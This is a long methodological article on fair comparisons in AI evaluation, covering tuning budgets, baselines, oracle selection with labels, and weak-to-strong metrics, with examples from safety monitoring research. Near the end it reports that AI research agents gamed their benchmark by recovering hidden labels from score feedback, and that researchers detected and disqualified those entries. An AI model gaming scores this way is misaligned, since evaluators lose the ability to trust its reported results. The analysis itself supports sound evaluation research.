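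(90.0 − 65.8) − (50.4 − 50.5) = 24.3 points

These 24.3 points disappear if either the information or the method is removed, so they can't be credited to either one alone. If the second run is added before the rule, the run appears to contribute 15.3 points and the rule 24.2. If the rule is added first, it appears to contribute nothing and the run appears to contribute 39.6. The split between labels and activations in the company's experiment depended on order in the same way.

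*Shapley values* remove the dependence on order by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order. The second run would get about 27.5 points and the rule about 12, because the interaction is shared equally. Equal sharing is a convention, and the result also depends on which other changes are in the experiment. In a factorial on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues credited access to the source document with a 32-point gain in the share of errors that a language-model judge found. When they also counted the choice of judge as a change, the document's credit fell to 10.5 points and the choice of judge received 18.1. The alternative judge was a small program that called every claim unsupported if it had no document, so without one it flagged every error but also many correct statements. Publishing the score for every combination lets readers see such effects.

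Xu repeated the experiment on sessions of 16 turns and found an interaction of 29.8 points. Xu also repeated it with monitors that had to detect *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. In this version, the second run reversed the user's opinion. The second run alone raised the average from 49.6% to 80.6%, the rule then added only 3.3 points, and the interaction was only 2.7 points. A large interaction on one task is therefore a poor guide to the size of the interaction on another.

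Even with two runs, the choice of rule involves a trade-off. In a further test, some replies mentioned a second personal detail in passing, which could also leak. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in the passing remark. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing remark but also blocked 75.7% of clean replies, because the assistant's harmless remarks varied from run to run.

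### Which results depend on the models

The strongest models Xu names are GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Much stronger models were available when the paper appeared in September 2026. The scores of 50.5% and 50.4% do not depend on the model's strength, because no model can beat chance when TV is 0.

The other scores could easily change. A newer model might compare two runs without being told to. If it reached 90% that way, the interaction would almost vanish and the gain would be due entirely to the second run. GPT-4o already scored 99% on sycophancy with two runs and no rule, and it fell to 89% with the rule. The 60.9% average on obvious leaks is also specific to these nine models and one prompt. Xu found no clear link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but nine models are too few to reveal anything but a strong link.

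Kumar and colleagues tested somewhat newer judges, up to Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Access to the document affected scores far more than the choice of judge did, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. The gap is not mathematically guaranteed, because a judge that already knows the facts may not need the document.

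### A bias that two AI judges missed

Test data can contain an unintended clue, and a technique that exploits it uses information that nobody listed as part of its access. In the first version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the customer's own value and the leaked value by hand for each of the 40 details. Two frontier language models reviewed all 40 pairs and certified that nobody could recognise a leak from a single reply.

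Xu then applied a *sign test*, which compares how often a difference goes one way with how often a fair coin would land heads. Of the 28 pairs whose values had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25. A fair coin produces a result at least that lopsided about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore have beaten chance by blocking larger or later values, without any ability to recognize leaks.

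Assigning the values by coin toss removed the clue and overturned three of Xu's findings. In one, about the value of information, models that could see the customer's true value but had no comparison rule had scored 90%. Their score fell to 68.2%, because some of their success had come from the size of the numbers. A model that had seemed stuck at 50% under every protocol reached 79%, and reasoning, which had appeared to make monitors worse, made them better.

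### A floor, a ceiling and one change at a time

Experimenters can use the same approach on ordinary data, where TV is unknown. They should first measure a *floor*, the technique's score when its input contains nothing relevant. To find it, the company could show its text monitor only the greeting at the start of each conversation. If the monitor scored well above 50%, the harmful and harmless conversations probably came from different sources, and the company would need to fix its test data before comparing techniques.

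The next step is to measure the ceiling by giving the technique evidence that settles the question and instructions for using it. Xu gave six models the customer's true value and the comparison rule, and all six scored 100%. If a technique fails even then, its method or the test is at fault, and its results with weaker evidence would reveal little about that evidence. The floor and ceiling also provide a scale, as they do for PGR. The score of 90.0% with a second run and the rule is about 80% of the way from the floor of 50.5% to the ceiling of 100%, although the ceiling comes from six models and the other two scores from nine.

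Between the floor and the ceiling, experimenters can measure the value of each kind of access as before, changing one at a time and retuning. If two changes might interact, they should test all four combinations. Each further change doubles the number, so four changes require 16 combinations. Experimenters who can't test them all should prioritize pairs that are likely to interact, such as a new source of evidence and the instructions for reading it.

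Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a single score. If the four scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, their interaction has a standard error of 2 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take four times as many test cases in every combination.

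## Giving every baseline the same tuning effort

Suppose the engineers at the invented company tried 100 configurations of their probe but only 5 of their fine-tuned text monitor. Both techniques could use the same labels and activations, but the probe had a much larger *tuning budget*, which is the number of configurations tried for a technique, along with the compute and human effort this takes. That difference could easily account for the probe's 1-point lead.

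### What extra tries are worth

Assume that the two techniques are in fact equally good. Random configurations of either have the same average score, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(single score ≤ v)ⁿ

The expected best score follows from this distribution.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | In points |
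|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The best of 100 configurations therefore beats the best of 5 by about 2.7 points on average, even when the techniques are equally good. If the company's engineers tried 95 more configurations of the text monitor, they should expect it to overtake the probe.

The first few tries matter most. Trying 20 configurations instead of 1 adds 3.7 points, while trying 100 instead of 50 adds only half a point. A baseline run once with default settings is therefore at a large disadvantage, but the difference between 50 tries and 60 matters little.

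Some of the gain from searching over configurations can be real. If the configurations differ in quality, the chosen probe will keep its advantage on new data, and the only mistake is to credit the method with a gain that came from the search. The chosen probe will fall back to the average on new data if the scores differ only by luck. Choosing on a validation set and scoring on a separate test set removes the part of the gain that is due to luck, but the comparison is still unfair if one method was tuned more than another.

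### How a neglected baseline misled a field

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran old methods on MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings for testing recommender systems. A system predicts ratings it has not seen, and its score is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Between 2013 and 2017, the best error reported for new methods fell from 0.7815 to 0.7634. All the new methods clearly beat the published scores for *matrix factorisation*, which describes each user and each film with a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match.

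One paper had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of matrix factorisation. Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully and got 0.7633, very slightly better than any published result on the benchmark. They then added information about dates and viewing histories, using techniques about ten years old, and the error fell to 0.7485. That gain of 0.015 was almost as large as the 0.018 improvement from the new methods over four years.

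The published results had contained a clue, because papers reported errors of 0.803 and 0.8256 for two baselines that were essentially the same method under different names. This difference was larger than all the progress the new methods had made.

The researchers had followed the usual good practices. They searched over hyperparameters, used public data and reported standard deviations for many results. One paper gave the Bayesian baseline a standard deviation of only 0.0004. However, a standard deviation measures how much results vary within one setup, not whether the setup is good. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the searches also left out choices an expert would make without thinking, such as shuffling the data or stopping training early. They add that more careful tuning might improve the newer methods too, so their result doesn't prove that matrix factorisation is the best method.

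The Netflix Prize, an earlier contest to predict film ratings, did much better. Early entrants got errors of about 0.93 with plain matrix factorisation, and others kept reworking it until they reached about 0.90. A slightly easier test set accounts for about 0.007 of that improvement, but the rest is still more than twice the 0.01 gain in the leading score between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. The methods that did best in the contest also did best when Rendle and colleagues ran them on MovieLens.

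They attribute the contrast to incentives. The contest rewarded low error regardless of method, so improving an old method was worthwhile. Researchers using MovieLens needed publications, and good results from old methods were hard to publish. More work on the baseline could also only make their new method look less impressive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI has the same weak incentive to break published results. It proposes that alignment researchers routinely try to break each other's findings, and that this work earn at least as much reward as an original discovery.

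### Copied numbers and unequal conditions

A misleadingly low baseline score can spread when later authors copy it. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, studied methods that train a network to place images of the same kind close together. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some of the low scores for older methods seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose code used only a small part of the information in each batch of images and set an important hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors cited the low scores instead of running the old methods.

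Some new methods also started from better networks. A widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while competing methods had used the older GoogleNet. Even before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a correct nearest match for 48.7% of images in a standard collection of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet.

Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of hyperparameter search each, then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The contrastive loss, an older method, came first on photographs of birds, with 68.1%. The best newer methods led it by about 4 points on photographs of cars and 3 points on photographs of products. The field had made some progress, but much less than its papers claimed.

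Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran a similar test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, using a software suite called DomainBed. They compared methods for training a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as cartoons. The baseline was plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training data.

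Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random configurations of each algorithm for each test domain and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets, and the best of eight specialised algorithms averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three rules they used for choosing configurations.

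Plain training also beat every result in the earlier literature, but this is weaker evidence against the specialised algorithms because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier researchers had used. They accept that some competing methods might improve with the same network and images.

These problems persist. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) lists many later cases of weak baselines, including some in which decades-old methods remained competitive on large modern datasets. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) measured how common the problem is in research on data with links, such as papers that cite one another. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least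 one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already reported for the same method.

That percentage probably overstates the neglect. A paper with dozens of results counts if just one of them is bad, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. Where neither paper gave a standard deviation, any difference counted as significant. The better score is also the best from all the papers that ran the method, so some of its advantage is luck. The extraction may also have sometimes matched results from different test protocols.

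Many of the gaps were large, though. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have at least halved the distance between the method and the best known result on that dataset. Weak scores were less common on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up what a baseline should achieve.

### Neglected baselines in safety research

Unlearning aims to remove particular information, such as private data, from a model without damaging its other knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) examines unlearning in models that handle both images and text. Most benchmarks in this area train every method with one shared configuration, but the methods work well in very different ranges of settings. The same protocol could support opposite conclusions about which of two algorithms was better. When the researchers searched for each method's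 best configuration separately, GADiff, a simple and well-established method, had the best overall balance between forgetting and retention.

A baseline that uses its inventors' published settings may be close to untuned when it is run on a new model or dataset. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that the best settings for unlearning do not transfer to other datasets or models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas, 2026) found something similar for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The best learning rate changed with the size of the model, and good settings on one training dataset were not reliably good on another.

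Mahadik and colleagues also found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on later benchmarks, so experimenters should tune every technique on the measure they plan to report, if they can afford to. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a single full evaluation of unlearning cost about $180 in fees for a language-model judge, so scoring 100 configurations of one method would have cost about $18,000. The researchers tuned on a cheaper measure and used the judge only for the final models. This compromise is reasonable, but it favours methods for which the cheaper measure better predicts the judge's scores.

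Matched tuning is sometimes feasible. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tried 100 configurations of each unlearning method and ran each one five times.

### Fixing the search and plotting its results

Experimenters should write down how they will tune every technique before they see any results. The plan should list the settings they will vary, the range of each, how they will pick values, the number of trials and the measure they will use to choose the best settings. It should also cover what happens if the best value lies at the edge of its range, since extending the range only for a favoured technique gives that technique more trials. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to keep models safe during fine-tuning, makes such plans easier to follow because it runs each experiment from a written record of the data, method, hyperparameters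 and tests.

Experimenters can match either the number of trials or the compute. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tried 50 random configurations of two text classifiers, a simple one based on word counts and a neural network. The network had the better top score, 40.5% against 39.8%, but with fewer than about 10 trials, the simple classifier had the better expected result. Each trial took 39 seconds for the network and 1.6 seconds for the simple classifier, which ran on cheaper hardware, so matching compute would help the simple classifier even more.

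A *tuning curve* shows such reversals by plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues estimate it from trials that the experimenters have already run:

Expected best of n = sum over scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower. Suppose five trials scored 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88. For n = 2, the chances that each score is the best of two draws are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, so the expected best is 85.6.

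*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is biased and finds that it tends to be too low. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes a try. Averaging the best score over the ten distinct pairs of trials removes the bias and gives 86.0. Both calculations assume that the experimenters chose configurations independently at random, so they don't apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next one.

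Dodge and colleagues also used tuning curves to estimate how much effort went into older results. For one paper on predicting whether one sentence follows from another, they needed about 20 trials to match the reported score of the paper's own model but only 2 to match that of the simplest baseline. With more tuning, all four models did substantially better than the paper had reported, and which model did best depended on the number of trials.

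An unequal comparison can still be useful if the technique that was tuned less wins, because tuning it more would not reverse the result. If the other technique wins, nobody can tell whether the method or the extra tuning was responsible.

### When techniques have different numbers of settings

Giving every technique the same number of trials can seem unfair to complicated ones, since ten trials may be plenty for a technique with one setting but too few to explore one with six. *Pre-DPO* (2025) dealt with this by using searches of different sizes. It first tried 7 values of one setting for DPO and 12 combinations of two settings for SimPO, a related method. It then tried four learning rates with the two best configurations of each method, for a total of 15 trials for DPO and 20 for SimPO. If the trials' scores had been random draws with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 5 extra trials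 would have raised SimPO's expected best score by only about a quarter of a point.

Larger differences in tuning budget are harder to dismiss, and Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. Researchers already know good hyperparameter ranges for popular methods from years of earlier work by others. Giving every method the same number of trials does not account for that work, which nobody can measure properly.

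But anyone who uses a complicated technique has to do the extra tuning it needs. The company should compare its monitors using the number of tuning trials it can run each time it retrains them. A researcher who wants to know the best the methods can achieve should keep tuning until both tuning curves are nearly flat, even if one technique needs 20 trials and the other needs 200. If the curves cross, the researcher should report that the better technique depends on the number of trials.

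Techniques can get equal trials without having identical settings. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on batches of 32 images, and a method called FastAP did poorly. With batches of 256, it did about as well as the others. Experimenters should let each technique have its own value for any setting that strongly affects it, unless deployment fixes that setting for all of them.

### Rerunning baselines

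Rerunning a baseline is usually better than copying its published score, which may come from a different model, dataset or budget. Implementations of the same algorithm can also perform very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, on a simulated running robot. With the same network design, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who chose the worst implementation as a baseline could report a huge improvement even if the new method were no better than the best TRPO implementation.

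Rendle and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of reruns. They want to discourage authors from running many baselines themselves, because people who don't know a method well will often run it badly. They prefer that authors take scores from standard benchmarks on which a community has tuned the older methods.

Experimenters should rerun the baseline under the conditions of their own comparison, then check that their version can match the best published score on a standard benchmark. If it can't, they should fix it before comparing it with anything new. Many safety tasks are too new to have a well-tuned benchmark, so experimenters could instead ask the baseline's inventors to check the setup and the search ranges.

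### Luck between training runs

Two runs of the same configuration can also give different results. Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the *random seed* determines many of them. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs produced accuracies ranging from 9% to 99%.

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times with the same hyperparameters and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. This shows that five runs can be too few, although one striking split out of 126 possible ones doesn't show how often this happens. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed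 had used more than five runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, but the usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100.

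Some apparent progress came from changing how researchers scored the runs. They usually average the scores from the end of training, but the published results for an algorithm called CURL used the maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL's reported results. Taking a maximum during scoring has the same effect as trying more configurations.

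Since few researchers can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which averages the scores left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. It varies less than the median. They also recommend giving a *bootstrap confidence interval*. A computer repeatedly draws a new set of runs at random from the actual runs on each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these summaries. To compare two techniques, experimenters should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

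Intervals from a handful of runs can still be too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in bootstrap intervals based on three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which four kinds of interval based on ten runs did not contain the average of 250 runs. A more conservative kind did contain it, but such intervals are often too wide to be useful.

Repeating only the winning configuration doesn't show how much the result depends on luck in the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this by repeating the whole search three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits. This takes a lot of compute, but without it a technique may win because its search happened to find a good configuration early.

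The company can estimate how many runs it needs. Suppose both monitors' scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs of each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a 1-point lead is very weak evidence that one monitor is better. Eighteen runs of each would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. The company would also need to collect more test conversations, because more runs would not remove the error from testing on only 1,000.

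## Finding where ground-truth labels enter

Tuning usually depends on labels. Whenever the invented company's engineers compare two configurations on validation conversations, they use the correct answers. This is fine for a probe that needs labels anyway, but not for an *unsupervised* technique, which is supposed to work without them. Researchers want such techniques for tasks where nobody can supply reliable labels, such as checking a model's answers to questions that are too hard for people. But they test the techniques on questions with known answers, and those answers can then influence the technique.

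Suppose an engineer at the company searches the chatbot's activations for a direction that splits conversations into two groups. The search algorithm uses no labels, but the engineer makes several other decisions that could depend on them.

| Decision | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversations to search | Balance harmful and harmless ones | Take them as they come |
| Which layer to read | Keep the most accurate | Keep the one with the lowest unsupervised loss |
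| Which end of the direction means "harmful" | Keep the more accurate orientation | Keep the one that agrees more often with a weak model |
| Where to set the alarm threshold | Maximise accuracy | Flag as many conversations as staff can review |
| When to stop training | Stop at the highest accuracy | Fix the number of steps in advance |
| Which version of the method to keep | Keep the one with the best test score | Keep the one that did best on other tasks |

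*Oracle selection* means making such choices with labels that would not exist in real use. It can show how well a technique could do with perfect choices, but not how well it would do for someone without labels.

### How PGR depends on the ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) for an experiment in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a large model, the student, on the small model's labels and another copy, the ceiling, on correct ones. The design therefore uses correct labels, but information about them should reach the student only through the small model's labels.

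If the weak model scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.50. If proper tuning lifts the ceiling to 84, PGR falls to 10/24, or 0.42, even though the student has not changed. Experimenters can tune the ceiling with correct labels because it is meant to show the score those labels make possible.

The ceiling should also get any other help that the student gets. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained *reward models*, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Their best method gave the student extra training on text without preference labels, and they gave the ceiling the same training. Otherwise, PGR would have reflected the benefit of the extra text as well as how well the student learned from a weak teacher.

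PGR becomes almost meaningless when the ceiling is barely above the weak teacher. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a PGR of 1,537.5% for a student that beat its teacher by only about 1.2 points. Their figures imply that the ceiling was only 0.08 points above the teacher. Another student scored 3.42 points below its teacher and got a PGR of −1,315.4%. The researchers also report raw gains, which makes such cases easy to recognise.

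Even without such extremes, a small gap magnifies noise in PGR. With 1,000 test examples, a student's score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That alone gives PGR a standard error of 0.07 when the gap is 20 points and 0.7 when it is 2 points.

On a single task, PGR ranks students in the same order as their raw scores, because it divides every gain by the same gap. Averaging over tasks can change the order. Suppose the gap is 20 points on one task and 1 point on another. Method A gains 5 points on the first task and 1 on the second, so its average PGR is 0.63. Method B gains 15 points on the first and none on the second, so its average is 0.38, although it gained more than twice as many points in total. Burns and colleagues use the median over their language tasks, which limits the effect of a few extreme values.

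### What it is worth to stop at the right moment

A student that learns from a weak teacher may first improve at the task and then start copying the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues observed this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Finding exactly when accuracy peaks requires ground-truth labels.

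On language tasks, stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 over stopping according to the weak labels. For reward models, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues describe stopping this way as cheating and say it is not a valid method. They used it to measure how much the student copied its teacher's errors, and they note that noise may make the peak scores slightly too high. The experiment used GPT-4-family models in 2023, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

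Using correct labels to decide when to stop training helps some techniques more than others. Burns and colleagues also tested a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when the teacher disagrees. For students much larger than their teachers, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points of PGR to plain training but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss. A comparison that used correct labels to stop both would therefore understate the benefit of the confidence loss by about 10 points.

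A report should also describe the stopping procedure. *Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes early stopping, which ends training when a validation score stops improving, from choosing the best *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) after a full training run. The second procedure has more checkpoints to choose from. Both use ground-truth labels if the validation score is computed from them.

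Any new method for resisting a teacher's errors should have to beat early stopping. Le and colleagues made this comparison for ANCHOR, which keeps the student's activations close to those of the original model. With plain training, one student beat its teacher by 1.71 points. Early stopping on a validation set raised the lead to 2.47 points, and ANCHOR raised it to 3.57. On that dataset, early stopping achieved about two-fifths of ANCHOR's improvement over plain training.

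### A field that relied on oracle selection

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, researchers train a classifier on labelled examples of one kind, such as photographs of animals, and adapt it to another kind, such as drawings, for which they have no labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences to see how researchers chose their final models. Of the 35 with official code, 30 had code that used the full set of target labels (here, the labels for the drawings).

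This was often not clear from the papers. Only 11 of the 35 named a selection rule, and only 2 of those 11 used the same rule in their code. Six papers named one of three specialised rules for selecting models without target labels, but the code for five of those papers used the labels anyway. Readers may have to check the code to find out how a technique's inventors chose its settings.

The three researchers, who had also rerun the metric learning methods, then tested algorithms from 20 papers. They ran 100 random configurations of each algorithm on each task and first used oracle selection, as others in the field did. Papers from 2021 had reported that the best algorithm beat DANN, an established algorithm, by up to 15.7 points on one image collection and 20.3 on another. In the new tests, the largest leads over DANN were 5.6 and 7.9 points.

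They next tried selecting models without target labels. One rule was to favor models whose predictions were confident for each image but spread about evenly across the categories. When adapting from product photographs to webcam pictures, the best available model had an accuracy of 94.7%, but the one selected with this rule had 77.4%. On most tasks, selecting without target labels reduced accuracy by much more than the best algorithm's lead over DANN.

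Some of that loss is an artefact, because the oracle kept the highest score among a huge number of checkpoints, and the highest score is partly luck. The rules also had to choose algorithms, not only settings. When Musgrave and colleagues fixed the algorithm, some combinations of algorithm and rule did fairly well. The algorithm MCC lost an average of 3.3 points with one rule and 11.6 with another, while the algorithm GVB lost 16.0 and 19.8 with the same two rules. The better algorithm for a real user may therefore depend on the selection rule, so researchers should compare each algorithm with the rule its users would follow.

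A simple selection rule can be a good default. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested selection rules on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms. For six of the algorithms, the best rule on average was to choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on labelled images of the original kind. This rule also did best on two of the four image collections, but other rules beat it on the other two, where accuracy on the original images was a poor guide.

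A selection rule can rank most checkpoints sensibly and still make a bad choice, because the user keeps only the top checkpoint. In one example, a rule's scores had a correlation of 0.585 with accuracy, but the checkpoints it scored highest were among the least accurate. Experimenters should therefore judge a rule mainly by the accuracy of the models it selects. Measuring that accuracy requires labels, so they have to test the rule on labeled tasks other than the one where they plan to use it.

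### Labels behind unsupervised probes

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of getting a language model to judge whether statements are true. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for much easier questions. One unsupervised method was *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Wen and colleagues' AI agents had also used. CCS shows the model each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.

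Canavan and colleagues disclose using correct labels in two places. They read every probe from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary school mathematics problems. For the unsupervised probes, they also chose which end of the direction means "true" by keeping the orientation with the higher AUROC. Using labels to pick a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts, would introduce them in the same way.

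Choosing the orientation this way turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. If the probe is good, finding its better orientation requires very little information. If a probe classifies 70% of statements correctly in its better orientation, a user who tested it on 11 labelled statements and chose the orientation that got most of them right would pick the better one about 92% of the time. A user whose probe is barely better than guessing would often choose wrongly, so oracle selection inflates the scores of the worst probes most.

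The researchers chose the orientation of the random baseline directions in the same way, which makes the comparison between unsupervised probes fairer. However, a probe trained on easy labelled questions already has an orientation, so the unsupervised probes had an advantage over it.

The main finding was that techniques that worked on idealised data often failed on harder data. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution.

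The unsupervised probes failed even though the researchers used labels to choose their orientation, which makes these failures more convincing. But the researchers also chose the layer that suited CCS on the ordinary problems, which may have exaggerated how much worse CCS did on the altered ones.

The mix of training examples can also depend on labels. Researchers often train unsupervised techniques on equal numbers of true and false statements, which requires knowing which are which. Canavan and colleagues tested techniques without this balance, using them to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No technique that used those examples got an AUROC above 75%. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% on a model with 70 billion parameters, but 67% on one with 8 billion.

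They also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good technique should be much more confident about the mathematics, but every technique without access to the correct labels was nearly as confident about the opinions. In real use, nobody would have the labels needed to notice such failures.

### Checking for leaked labels

An unsupervised technique that does as well as training on correct labels may be an advance, or labels may have leaked into the experiment. This question arises for Internal Coherence Maximization, a technique from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). It searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another, where a language model can predict each label from the rest. Models trained on those labels matched models trained on correct ones in tests of mathematics and truthfulness.

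The researchers doubted their own result. They repeated the experiment on several datasets, then copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the technique on that file. One of them also reproduced the findings on a different model with separately written code.

Another of their experiments could reveal leaks, although they designed it to show a limit of the technique. They asked a model to judge which of two poems was better, and secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The technique did no better than guessing, as it should, because nothing in the task revealed this preference. A score well above 50% would have suggested a leak. Other experimenters can add an arbitrary task like this with little effort, but it won't detect a leak that affects only one of their other datasets.

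### Test scores as a source of labels

In Wen and colleagues' automated research project, where AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97, some agents recovered labels from their test scores. If an agent changed one yes-or-no answer and PGR rose, the new answer was correct. These agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, but with exact scores, 1,001 submissions are enough to recover all the labels for 1,000 questions.

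Agents also found labels without using the scoring server. On coding tasks, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's own knowledge. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. The 0.97 came from a different task, predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. Wen and colleagues considered that task harder to cheat on.

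The comparison with the two human researchers, whose best PGR was 0.23, was unequal in other ways. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, while two people could work at most 336 hours in seven days. The agents also started with the code for the humans' baselines, and the researchers suggested a different direction to each agent. Without those suggestions, the agents still got almost three times the human score.

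The result is good evidence that these agents, given this much computing time and feedback, can find high-scoring methods. It doesn't show that they would beat people given as many scored attempts and as much computing time.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on coding. The researchers allowed new hyperparameter tuning for these tests, so they tested whether the methods transferred but not whether the original settings did.

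When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but its PGR was 0.78 according to the full write-up. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's preferences poorly, since they tried only a simple choice between A and B. This one failure and the 0.97 are both weak evidence about whether the other methods would work on a production model.

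### People who could not see their scores

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, closed one of these routes. Agents had to submit trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not recover labels by changing one answer at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten problems, such as deception.

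For comparison with the agents, Chen and colleagues implemented 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each. They do not consider the comparison direct, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They also point out that the agents' result is inflated, like the best result from many configurations, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

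The best-known figures from the study make the difference look larger than it is. The agents' 85% on deception is the average of the best scores from several runs, while the humans' 20% is the average of all six proposals. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a fairer test of the human ideas, the researchers started 30 new runs from human ideas and 30 from directions that the agents chose themselves. In both groups, the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas were about as good a starting point as the agents' own. The test does not show how well people would do if they made the revisions themselves.

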